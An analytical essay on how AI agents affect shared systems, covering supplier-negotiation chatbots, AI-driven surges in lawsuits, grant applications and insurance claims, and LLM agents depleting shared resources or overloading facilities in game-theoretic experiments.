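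These systems also give the software much less discretion than the simulations do. Walmart's staff decided in advance which concessions the chatbot could make, and the chatbot guided suppliers through structured scripts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, such tools produce deterministic outcomes, so the same inputs always lead to the same result. That should prevent arithmetic errors like GPT-4o-mini's, although an error in the rules could recur in every contract.

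Companies differ in how much human approval they require. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk. Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

### Savings that the supplier pays for

Much of the other evidence comes from Pactum itself. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* claims more than 50,000 negotiations and over $21 million in discounts. That is about $420 per negotiation, excluding the value of later payment. Pactum also says that payment times rose by a median of 30 days, but this median covers only suppliers that improved their terms, so the median for all suppliers may be much lower.

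Other reports often repeat such claims. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website as its source that Walmart extended payment terms with thousands of suppliers. A Pactum press release (2026) says customers can let agents negotiate alone within set limits. It quotes a satisfied manager at SUEZ UK, a water and waste company, but gives no figures for savings.

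Even an accurate figure for the buyer's savings would not show that a contract is efficient. Suppose a buyer borrows at 5% a year and its small supplier at 12%. Paying a 1 million euro bill 30 days later saves the buyer about 4,100 euros in interest and costs the supplier about 9,900. Both would do better if the buyer paid on the original date in return for a 7,000 euro discount, but the buyer's records would still show the later payment date as a success.

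Suppliers' opinions of the chatbots are mostly favorable, but the surveys are limited. Harvard Business Review reports that 83% found Walmart's system easy to use, but the interviews were with suppliers that had reached a deal. About 75% preferred the chatbot to a person, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions that companies using Pactum's software had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

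Experiments independent of the vendors suggest why relationships might suffer. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), business students in two experiments and professional negotiators in a third played suppliers negotiating with a buyer's chatbot based on ChatGPT. A chatbot told to compete won larger discounts and better payment terms than one told to collaborate, and it finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the outcome, and were more willing to deal with it again.

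Suppliers also responded to the competitive chatbot with more insistent and intimidating language. A firm making a single purchase might accept that, but one that depends on a supplier for years could lose more from the damaged relationship than it gained in discounts. Herold and colleagues measured whether suppliers wanted future dealings, but not whether they later raised prices or left.

### When the supplier also uses an agent

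In the Walmart pilot and in Herold and colleagues' experiments, only the buyer used AI. A person answered for the supplier and could take time to think, which helps explain the 11 days. Some firms expect this to change. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the US company Genuine Cable Group was training a chatbot to negotiate with its suppliers, and its chief executive expected customers' chatbots to negotiate with the company.

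With agents on both sides, a negotiation could take minutes, and human approval would probably cause most of the remaining delay. Requiring approval only for the final contract would avoid a wait after every offer and still let each firm catch a contract that would lose it money. But neither firm's reviewer could reliably tell whether a different contract would be better for both firms, because neither can see the other firm's borrowing costs or demand forecast.

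## Filings: how cheap submissions overload reviewers

Two firms whose agents negotiate a contract each pay for their own reviewers, but firms that apply for patents, grants or insurance payments share reviewers whom someone else employs. Each applicant can therefore gain by filing more, even though the extra filings delay reviews for everyone. AI can make this worse because it cuts the cost of writing a filing more easily than the cost of checking one.

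### A contest over one prize

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such races in 1980. Suppose n firms compete for one prize worth V, such as a public grant. Each filing costs c to prepare and has the same chance of winning as any other. A firm that submits x filings while its rivals submit y in total expects to gain:

Vx/(x + y) − cx

One more filing raises the firm's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², so it keeps filing until Vy/(x + y)² = c. If the firms are all alike, y is (n − 1)x, and each firm submits:

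x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

The table shows the result for five firms and a prize of 1,000,000 euros, before and after AI reduces the cost of a filing.

| | 10,000 euros per filing | 1,000 euros per filing |
|---|---|---|
| Filings per firm | 16 | 160 |
| Filings to review | 80 | 800 |
| Each firm's chance of winning | 20% | 20% |
| Total spending by the firms | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Each firm's average gain | 40,000 | 40,000 |

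Cheaper drafting saves the firms nothing, and the office has ten times as much to read. At the old cost, if every firm filed once, each would still have a 20% chance of winning and would gain 190,000 euros on average. But a firm whose four rivals each filed once would do best to file 16 times. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by filing more when the others hold back, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back.

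The result depends mainly on the assumption that reviewers cannot tell good filings from bad ones. If they could always find the best idea, a firm would gain nothing by filing weaker variants alongside it.

The model also keeps the number of firms fixed. New entrants would add filings, but the total could not exceed V/c, which is 100 at the old cost and 1,000 at the new one. The lower cost therefore matters much more here than the number of firms.

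Finally, there is one prize of a fixed size. A research budget roughly fits this description, but a court has no fixed number of judgments to award. A plaintiff also does not improve a case by filing it 16 times, so an increase in lawsuits must come mainly from people who would not otherwise have sued.

For grants, the assumption about reviewers is partly realistic. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which different reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, by Bulla and Mikula, reports that only about 5% of recent proposals for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships scored below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The proposals may have improved, but scores bunched near the top still make it harder for a funder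 to choose between them.

### When the race settles and when it escalates

An overloaded office can take longer to decide, screen filings less carefully, or automate its reviews. Delay can slow the race to file if a later decision is worth less to applicants. If waiting an extra year halves the value of a grant, firms in the model file half as much and the race levels off, but the winner gets a less useful grant.

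Crude screening may not discourage firms from filing. If the office reads a random 80 of the 800 filings, each firm's share of those read will, on average, match its share of those submitted, so no firm has a reason to file less. Hasty review can even attract weak filings. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting submissions, cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less for prior art and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

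A stricter screen can also add work if applicants refile or appeal. Let r be the share of filings that the office rejects, and m the average number of new filings that follow each rejection. If rm is below 1, 100 original filings lead to this many reviews in total:

100/(1 − rm)

Suppose the office rejects half of all filings, and applicants refile after one rejection in five. Then rm, the average number of new filings per review, is 0.1, and the office conducts about 111 reviews for every 100 original filings. If AI makes it easy to refile after nine rejections in ten, and the office responds to the load by rejecting 80%, rm rises to 0.72 and the number of reviews to about 357. The load still settles. But if each rejection leads to 1.5 new filings at the same rejection rate, perhaps because applicants split their claims, rm is 1.2, and every round is 20% larger than the last until the office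 limits refiling or applicants run out of money.

Hiring reviewers helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling an otherwise fixed review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year.

### Lawsuits, patents and public comments

The most detailed evidence is about people who sue without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3% of cases. Afterward the share was 16.9%, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter. Total cases rose by only 2.9%, because lawyers filed slightly fewer.

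To see how much of this involved AI, Cohen-Sasson searched complaints in two large categories of cases for three signs: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints had these features before ChatGPT was released. After subtracting that baseline, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of the later complaints written without a standard court form showed signs of AI drafting.

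The filings with visible signs of AI use are probably too few to explain the whole rise in self-represented filings, since the additional filings make up about 35% of all such filings after ChatGPT's release. However, lighter uses of AI may leave no visible signs. The filers were people using AI tools, not agents filing for institutions.

The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints, so court staff had more to check. But among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. This suggests that judges can still recognize many weak complaints, contrary to the contest model's main assumption. If so, the burden on courts would come mainly from reading and dismissing those complaints.

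There is less evidence on patents. Naito cites a trade press report that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The report linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, not to agents that filed on their own. One month of data is not enough to tell how much AI contributed or whether the increase lasted.

Institutions were already flooding regulators with comments before language models became widespread. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them. Regulators are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, so submitting more comments should help a firm less than submitting more grant applications would. Reviewers can easily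 group identical comments, but AI can make grouping harder by wording each one differently.

### Grant applications

Research funders report rapid growth in applications. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* covers 12 funders in six countries. Applications to these funders were 17% above the 2022 level in 2024 and 57% above it in 2025, which implies a rise of about a third between 2024 and 2025. Growth since 2022 was 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and 142% for the Marie Curie fellowships. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026), the latest Marie Curie round funded 9.6% of applicants.

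Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* reports success rates as low as 2% in parts of Horizon Europe, the EU's research program. AI may be one cause, but the article notes that other factors also play a part.

Falling success rates are an even less reliable sign of flooding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reports in *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) that applications for its research project grants rose 12.9% to 62,592, while the success rate fell from 18.5% to 13.0%. But NIH also made 20.5% fewer awards. If it had made as many as the year before, the success rate would have been 16.4%, so the additional applications account for only about 2 points of the 5.5-point drop.

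Individual applicants may still gain from using AI. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) compared proposals from two US universities that had low and high AI involvement (the 25th and 75th percentiles). High involvement was associated with about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding, but had no significant association with National Science Foundation funding. If NIH can fund only a fixed number of projects, this advantage would disappear once all applicants used AI equally well.

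These applicants were researchers using AI tools. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports warnings that autonomous agents could further increase the number of applications, but this is a forecast.

### Hospitals' and insurers' systems

Health insurance claims are the closest example of AI agents filing for institutions. US hospitals use AI to turn medical records into billing codes, and insurers use it to check the resulting claims. More complex diagnoses usually bring higher payments. In CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*, the head of the insurer Centene complains that emergency patients with a fever suddenly "all have sepsis", a life-threatening condition that costs more to treat.

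Insurers and hospitals disagree about how much AI has added to bills. HFMA (2026), an association for healthcare finance staff, reports an estimate of $2.3 billion from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025. The estimate comes from a data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a later Blue Cross Blue Shield figure of $942 million through 2025. The two estimates may not cover the same claims.

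The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* found that hospitals recorded more admissions as complex without a matching increase in the care such patients usually need. It links this to AI using vendors' announcements and hospital surveys, which are weak evidence that AI caused the change.

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated and says they ignore other causes. One expert on the hospitals' side told HFMA that some of the increase may also come from more accurate records. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that makers of the billing tools blame the billing system instead. The insurers, hospitals and toolmakers all have money at stake.

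Insurers have responded by cutting payments for honest and inflated claims alike. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* summarizes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that describes across-the-board downcoding, in which insurers pay for a simpler service than the hospital billed. Suppose an insurer cuts every bill by 10% because it expects inflated claims. A hospital with an honest bill of $1,000 now receives $900, so it has a reason to bill about $1,111 to receive the full $1,000. If enough hospitals do this, the insurer has a reason to cut further.

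Insurers' software also affects how much hospitals write. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, a manager at a billing company explains that the software approves simple requests and sends the rest for closer review. Hospitals do not know the criteria, which can change, so they may add clinical detail, hoping for automatic approval.

The number of appeals could grow too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical Denials*, which relies heavily on a vendor's account, reports an initial denial rate of 11.8% for 2024 and that only 14% of providers use AI to manage denials. Wider use would make appeals easier to file and could increase the number of appeals per denial.

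Each side's AI system can save its own institution money while making the whole process longer. According to the Peterson report, AI reduces the cost of preparing and deciding requests, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced the average cost per claim. Participants in the institute's discussions feared that AI would add activity without making the process more efficient. People remain involved on both sides, since staff edit appeals and insurers say that AI does not make the final decision to deny care.

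### Sound claims that were too expensive to file

Some of the additional filings are worth having. Suppose a claim would pay 5,000 euros and costs 3,000 to prepare. It is worth filing only if the chance of success is above 60%. If AI cuts the cost to 300, any chance above 6% is enough. The new filings include claims with a 50% chance and nearly hopeless ones, and reviewers have to separate them.

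The court data offer some support for this view. Among complaints written without a court form, 79.4% of those flagged for AI came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. The study found no significant difference in win rates, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for one side, too few to rule out a difference. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest.

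AI could also help hospitals and patients challenge wrongful denials. Colorado Politics' *Healthcare Freefall* (2026) cites Stanford researchers who argue that easier appeals would give insurers a stronger reason to avoid them. Private Medicare plans approved 93% of requests for advance authorization from 2019 to 2023, and AI could approve the clear cases immediately. But the researchers warn that cheaper checks could lead insurers to require authorization more often. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief on the same research, also describes AI as a possible remedy for high administrative costs and wrongful denials.

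The benefit of additional filings depends largely on whether one filer's gain is another's loss. An insurer owes payment on every valid claim, so one more valid claim need not take money from another hospital. When a funder has a fixed budget, extra proposals can only change who wins. The funder benefits if a newcomer has a better project, but not if established applicants send more proposals just to keep the same chance of winning.

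### Fees and deposits

In the contest, a fee of 9,000 euros per filing would bring the total cost of each filing back to 10,000 euros and the number of filings back to 16 per firm. The firms would still spend 800,000 euros, but 720,000 of it would go to the office, which could use it to hire reviewers. The fee would also stop anyone with a sound claim worth 5,000 euros from filing.

Patent applicants adjust to whatever the patent office charges for. The European Patent Office charges for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent protects) beyond the fifteenth. Naito cites research which found that after the office introduced such fees in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Patent descriptions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length.

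A deposit that the office refunds for sound filings would be more selective. With a deposit of 10,000 euros, an applicant with a 90% chance of a refund expects to lose 1,000 euros, while one with a 10% chance expects to lose 9,000. But this works only if reviewers can recognize sound filings. Small firms also may not have the money to set aside.

### Caps on applications

After some researchers used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, NIH (2025) limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

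The cap directly affects few people. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. The cap can stop extreme cases, but not growth from thousands of researchers who each apply once or twice. Almost all the applications in NIH's fiscal 2025 figures predate the cap, so those figures are only a baseline for judging its effect.

A laboratory that has used up one researcher's six applications could also get around the limit by naming a colleague as principal investigator instead. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts only toward the limits of the researchers it names as principal investigators.

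The European Research Council plans to make some unsuccessful applicants wait up to three years before they reapply, which would reduce the number of filings that follow each rejection. According to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026), opponents argue that the rule would discourage bold proposals and particularly harm early-career researchers and those at institutions with fewer resources. Limits can also face legal challenges. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a lawsuit.

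### Why a cap can lead to denser filings

A reviewer's load is the number of filings multiplied by the time each one takes. Naito argues that a cap limits only the number, so applicants will use AI to add claims, pages and references to each filing. If a firm's chance of winning in the contest model depended on its total pages, the same formula would give the number of pages, so a cap on filings would not reduce the reading at all. Page limits would help, although AI can fit more argument into the same space.

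Naito proposes combining a cap with a score based on features that software can count. The score compares each feature with its median in older filings and multiplies the results, ignoring any that are below the median. A patent application with twice the median number of claims, words and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Filings that score above a threshold would require extra effort, such as a verified person waiting at an office for hours. Naito uses waiting to show that such a rule is possible but does not recommend that version. Waiting would do little to deter valuable filings. If a filing is worth 10,000 euros and the person waiting costs 30 euros an hour, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours to cost more than the filing is worth.

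In Naito's simulations, under the assumed growth rates, this combination postpones overload by a median of three years compared with simply adding reviewers. The advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to evade the score within about six years. If filings do not become more demanding, a cap alone prevents overload for the full 30 years of the simulation. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether applicants respond to caps with denser filings, but Naito has no data on this. The extra citations in the flagged court complaints show that AI-assisted filings can be denser, but those plaintiffs faced no cap.

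### Triage and lotteries

Funders can also use AI to reduce the time they spend on each filing. The Spanish funder La Caixa uses language models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people check the results before it rejects any proposals. Applicants could respond by testing drafts on similar models, which would make strong and weak proposals harder to tell apart. NIH, by contrast, prohibits its reviewers from using AI to write critiques but allows applicants limited use of it, so drafting may speed up more than review.

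If a funder cannot rank the remaining proposals, it could hold a lottery in which each applicant gets one entry, however many proposals they sent. A second proposal would then not improve an applicant's chance of winning, although a firm might still try to enter through several subsidiaries.

Courts have fewer options because people have a right to bring a case. Cohen-Sasson argues against banning self-represented plaintiffs from using AI, since a ban would be hard to enforce and could block valid claims. Cohen-Sasson instead suggests that courts train their staff, improve how they sort new cases and carefully test AI tools of their own.

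## Shared infrastructure: depletion and overload

Heavy use of some shared resources reduces what they can supply later. If users overdraw a fishery or a self-renewing energy reserve, it may yield less for a long time afterward. These are common-pool resources, meaning that many users can draw on them and each withdrawal leaves less for the others. Other infrastructure, such as a row of charging points, is fully available again the next day however many people tried to use it. The danger there is that too many agents will try to use it at once, and a rule that prevents depletion may do nothing to prevent this overload.

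### How a reserve renews itself

Biologists often describe renewal with the logistic rule. If a reserve holds S units and has room for K, then in each round it gains:

rS(1 − S/K)

The rate r determines how fast the reserve recovers. The reserve gains little when it is nearly empty, because there is little left to grow, or nearly full, because there is little room for growth. The gain is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. Users can then take that amount every round without shrinking the reserve, so it is called the maximum sustainable yield.

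Suppose a reserve has room for 60 units, starts at 30, and has a growth rate r of 0.611. It gains about 9.2 units in the first round. If its users take 11 units every round, the reserve shrinks by only 1.8 at first, so they have little warning. But a smaller reserve renews more slowly, so it shrinks by 6.6 in the ninth round and is empty in the tenth.

### Why open access leads to overuse

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) why users overdraw a resource that anyone may use freely, a condition called open access. Suppose a fishing ground has room for 100 tons of fish and r is 1. Each boat catches 1% of the stock per month and costs 0.2 to run, and a ton of fish sells for 1. With n boats, the stock settles at 100 − n tons.

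| | Boats | Stock | Monthly catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest profit | 40 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 50 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Open access | 80 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Boats keep arriving as long as another one would earn more than it costs. Each owner counts the new boat's catch but ignores the fish that the other boats will no longer find. The fleet eventually grows to twice its most profitable size. It then catches a third less fish than the smaller fleet would, and nobody makes a profit.

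Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where herders keep adding animals to a shared pasture. Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities have preserved shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Unlike Hardin's herders, these communities decided who could use the resource, monitored one another, and punished first violations lightly and repeated ones more severely.

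Users may also show restraint without rules. If the same few keep drawing on a reserve and care enough about later rounds, each may protect it out of self-interest, much as two hospitals may keep ordering honestly.

### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested language models on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

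Each agent could take 10 tons a month, or 120 over 12 months. Seven of the 13 models in the main results averaged only about 20 tons, because their agents usually exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. When a newcomer with instructions to maximize its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could communicate. Groups also did better when the prompt asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

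Companies have since replaced all these models, but newer ones can fail too. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B and no communication. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the resource lasted for an average of 27% of the 12 rounds. A prompt that asked agents to infer the others' intentions reduced this to 16%, apparently because agents that expected others to harvest had a reason to harvest first. When another prompt asked each agent to work out whether the users had to divide the resource and what its own part should be, the resource lasted for 85% of the rounds.

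### Four electricity users and one reserve

In the July 2026 energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents received no such hint. Each run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent managed a household-sized electricity user that needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh of surplus during the day. Even if a user stored its whole surplus, it still needed 2.75 kWh from the shared reserve, or 11 kWh per round for all four users.

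An agent could request less from the reserve by switching off some of its user's flexible demand. When requests exceeded what the reserve held, every user received the same fraction of its request and the public grid supplied the rest. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past withdrawals, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds. Their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's later capacity for everyone, but did not tell them to preserve it.

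The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only the rate of renewal. The maximum sustainable yield was 13.75 kWh in the most abundant condition and 9.17 kWh in the scarcest, which uses the same numbers as the earlier example. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, on average, over the run. The last two rows are the researchers' calculations for self-interested users who value each round at 95% or 90% of the one before.

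| | Demand equals maximum yield | Demand 10% above it | Demand 20% above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| Self-interested users, 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-interested users, 90% | 0% | 35.6% | 58.2% |

In the most abundant condition, the average shortfall was zero for all three models. In the scarcest condition, the users practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average in round 14 for Grok and round 20 for GPT. They then had to buy energy from the grid, and at least 93% of these purchases came in the second half of the run.

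The four users could have preserved the reserve by giving up only about 1.8 of the 11 kWh they wanted per round, or roughly 5% of each user's nighttime demand. At half capacity, the reserve renewed by 9.17 kWh per round.

The shortfalls were even larger when the researchers made renewal faster and raised demand in proportion, so slow renewal was not the cause. Asking the models to reason more cut Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest condition from 45.5% to 10.2%, but did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

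### Impatience instead of a tragedy

Self-interested users can be expected to deplete Gordon's fishery. The energy reserve is different because it has only four users, and all of them will need it again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at least 94% as much as the one before it. At 90%, they would deplete it about as much as Grok did. The other two models' results fell between the calculated outcomes for 90% and 92%. The researchers therefore blame impatience and not self-interest alone.

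This degree of impatience is not extreme. A user with a 95% weight values a kilowatt-hour ten rounds from now at 60% of one today, and a user with a 90% weight values it at 35%. The agents did not know how long the run would last, so an agent that saw a 10% chance of the run ending after each round would have had good reason to use a 90% weight. An institution could reduce that uncertainty by telling its agent how long it will depend on the reserve.

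The comparison describes what happened to the reserve but not how the models reasoned. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Their benchmark is also approximate. It covers only users who contribute, save and withdraw fixed proportions, and a difference of a few percentage points in patience separates preservation from heavy depletion. A somewhat different model of the users' interests could move that boundary above 95% patience, and the depletion would then look more like an ordinary tragedy of the commons.

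### Larger groups

An agent that leaves a unit in a reserve shares the benefit with the reserve's other users. It can expect to recover about a quarter of what the unit later yields if there are four equal users, but less than 2% if there are 64. Self-interest therefore protects a reserve much less well in a large group.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that would benefit either the group or the individual agent, and to turn each strategy into a program. The programs then played several games, including a 20-round game in which each player took either a small or a large share of a renewable resource.

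When every program had group-minded instructions, the programs written by Claude and GPT preserved most of the value in groups of all sizes. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they scored only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

The researchers also simulated users who copied the model and instructions of more successful users. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded instructions, and the resource produced 91% of its possible value on the same scale. In groups of 64, the figures were 19% and 15%. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained players, whose high returns then attract imitators, but this hardly ever happens in large groups.

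These percentages depend on how readily users copy one another, and real institutions might not know how well their rivals' agents perform. The effect of group size persisted when the researchers changed those assumptions. An agreement that works among four firms sharing a reserve may therefore fail if the operator opens it to 60 more.

### Seven agents and two places

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard overload problem in 1994, using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. Each person must decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) gives the usual payoffs, a gain for going to an uncrowded bar and a loss for going to a crowded one.

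Suppose seven delivery firms share a depot with two charging points, and each firm's agent decides at the same moment whether to send a van. A firm that sends one gets a payoff of 1 if at most two vans arrive. If more arrive, they block the entrance and each firm that sent one gets −1. A firm that doesn't send a van gets 0.

Any outcome in which exactly two vans arrive is a Nash equilibrium, because a third firm that sent one would get −1 instead of 0. There are 21 such pairs, and each firm prefers the pairs that include it. As with the document formats, the agents may have no way to settle on one of them. In another equilibrium, each agent sends its van about 26% of the time. Sending a van then has the same expected payoff as staying away, which is 0, so on average the firms gain nothing from the charging points. If they took turns, each would average 2/7, or about 0.29.

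The depot is a congestion game, in which an agent's payoff depends on how many others choose the same resource. As *The Coordination Gap* (2026) recounts, Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and showed that they always have an equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random. Agents eventually reach such an equilibrium if they switch one at a time, each to a less congested option, but they may not if they all switch at once, because the shortest queue can then become the longest.

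### Why correlated choices are dangerous

Suppose each agent sends its van with probability 2/7, so two vans arrive on average. The agents might decide independently, or they might be copies of one model that always decide alike.

| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vans | 2 | 2 |
| Rounds with an overload | 32% | 29% |
| Average number of vans in an overload | 3.4 | 7 |
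| Rounds with no vans | 9% | 71% |
| Average number of points in use without an overload | 0.9 | 0 |

The correlated agents overload the charging points slightly less often, but each overload brings five vans too many, and both points stand idle the rest of the time. A count of overloads alone would miss both problems. The correlated agents are far more dangerous for a power grid or hospital network, where a larger overload does more damage.

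The variance of the number of arrivals captures the difference. With N agents that each go with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, it is:

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this formula to argue that correlation makes overloads more likely. This is true for four agents and two places, where perfect correlation raises their frequency from 31% to 50%, but not in the example with seven agents. Correlation always increases the variance, though, which rises from 1.4 to 10 in the seven-agent example.

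As with the suppliers' bids, sharing a model or the same recent data can be enough to correlate the agents' choices. Yuan and colleagues derive a limit on how well identical agents can avoid each other. If two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight, whatever the model or prompt. If they have to clear all eight targets, two at a time, their chance of never colliding is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.

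The experiments allowed ten steps for this task, so the agents could recover from some collisions. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B still finished in only 41% of runs, compared with 97% when both had to choose the same target. Similarity between copies of one model helps them in a stag hunt but makes it harder for them to divide scarce places.

Ilami and Heydari also had their ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play an El Farol game, and the group tended to do worse as agents saw more of one another's past choices. The agents tried to avoid doing what others had done, but shared information could lead them to crowd in or stay away together. A depot operator that publishes every firm's past visits might therefore make arrivals less even.

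### Whether more capable agents do worse

Mori and Johnson tested groups of three or four agents in a similar game and report that larger models caused more overloads. With four agents and two places, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Agents that flipped coins would have overloaded it in 31%.

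The comparison does not show that greater capability was the cause, because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this limitation. They also report no margins of error. The personalities had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three large-model agents with one place, overloads occurred in 25% of rounds when all the agents were cautious and in 89% when all were optimistic.

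The scoring also encouraged overload. An agent scored 1 for going when there was room or staying away when there was an overload, and −1 otherwise. With four agents and two places, self-interested agents that choose at random should go about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The small models came close to this. Even an overload in every round can be an equilibrium. If the same three agents always go, none of them gains by staying away, because the overload would then end and it would still score −1. An operator that wants to avoid overload can reasonably judge the agents against coin flips, but the researchers had told the agents to maximize their own scores.

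The published figures also seem inconsistent. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a category of 42 agents that, on average, joined an overload in 21% of rounds. Overloading two places takes at least three of the four agents, so if these runs had overloads in 72.5% of rounds, their agents must have joined one in at least 54% of rounds on average. The 19 agents alone would then have joined overloads more times than the 21% average allows for all 42.

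The seven agents in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used very small, old models such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received a list of recent attendance figures and predicted the next number, which other software turned into the agent's probability of attending. The paper uses "more intelligence" to mean mixing different models, letting agents adjust how closely they follow the prediction, and letting them form groups. Despite the title, it does not compare more and less capable models.

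Versions with these additions had more overloads than the simplest version when there were places for less than about half of the agents, and almost none when there were places for more. But Johnson calculated the result for the simplest version from a formula instead of running a model. In that version, each agent goes with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, while agents in the other versions knew neither number.

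Johnson also reports that some agents won 84% of the time with one place available, although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. In this game too, an agent wins if it stays away when the system overloads. Most of these wins must therefore have gone to agents that did not use the resource, and such wins would be of little use to a hospital whose monitor needed to transmit.

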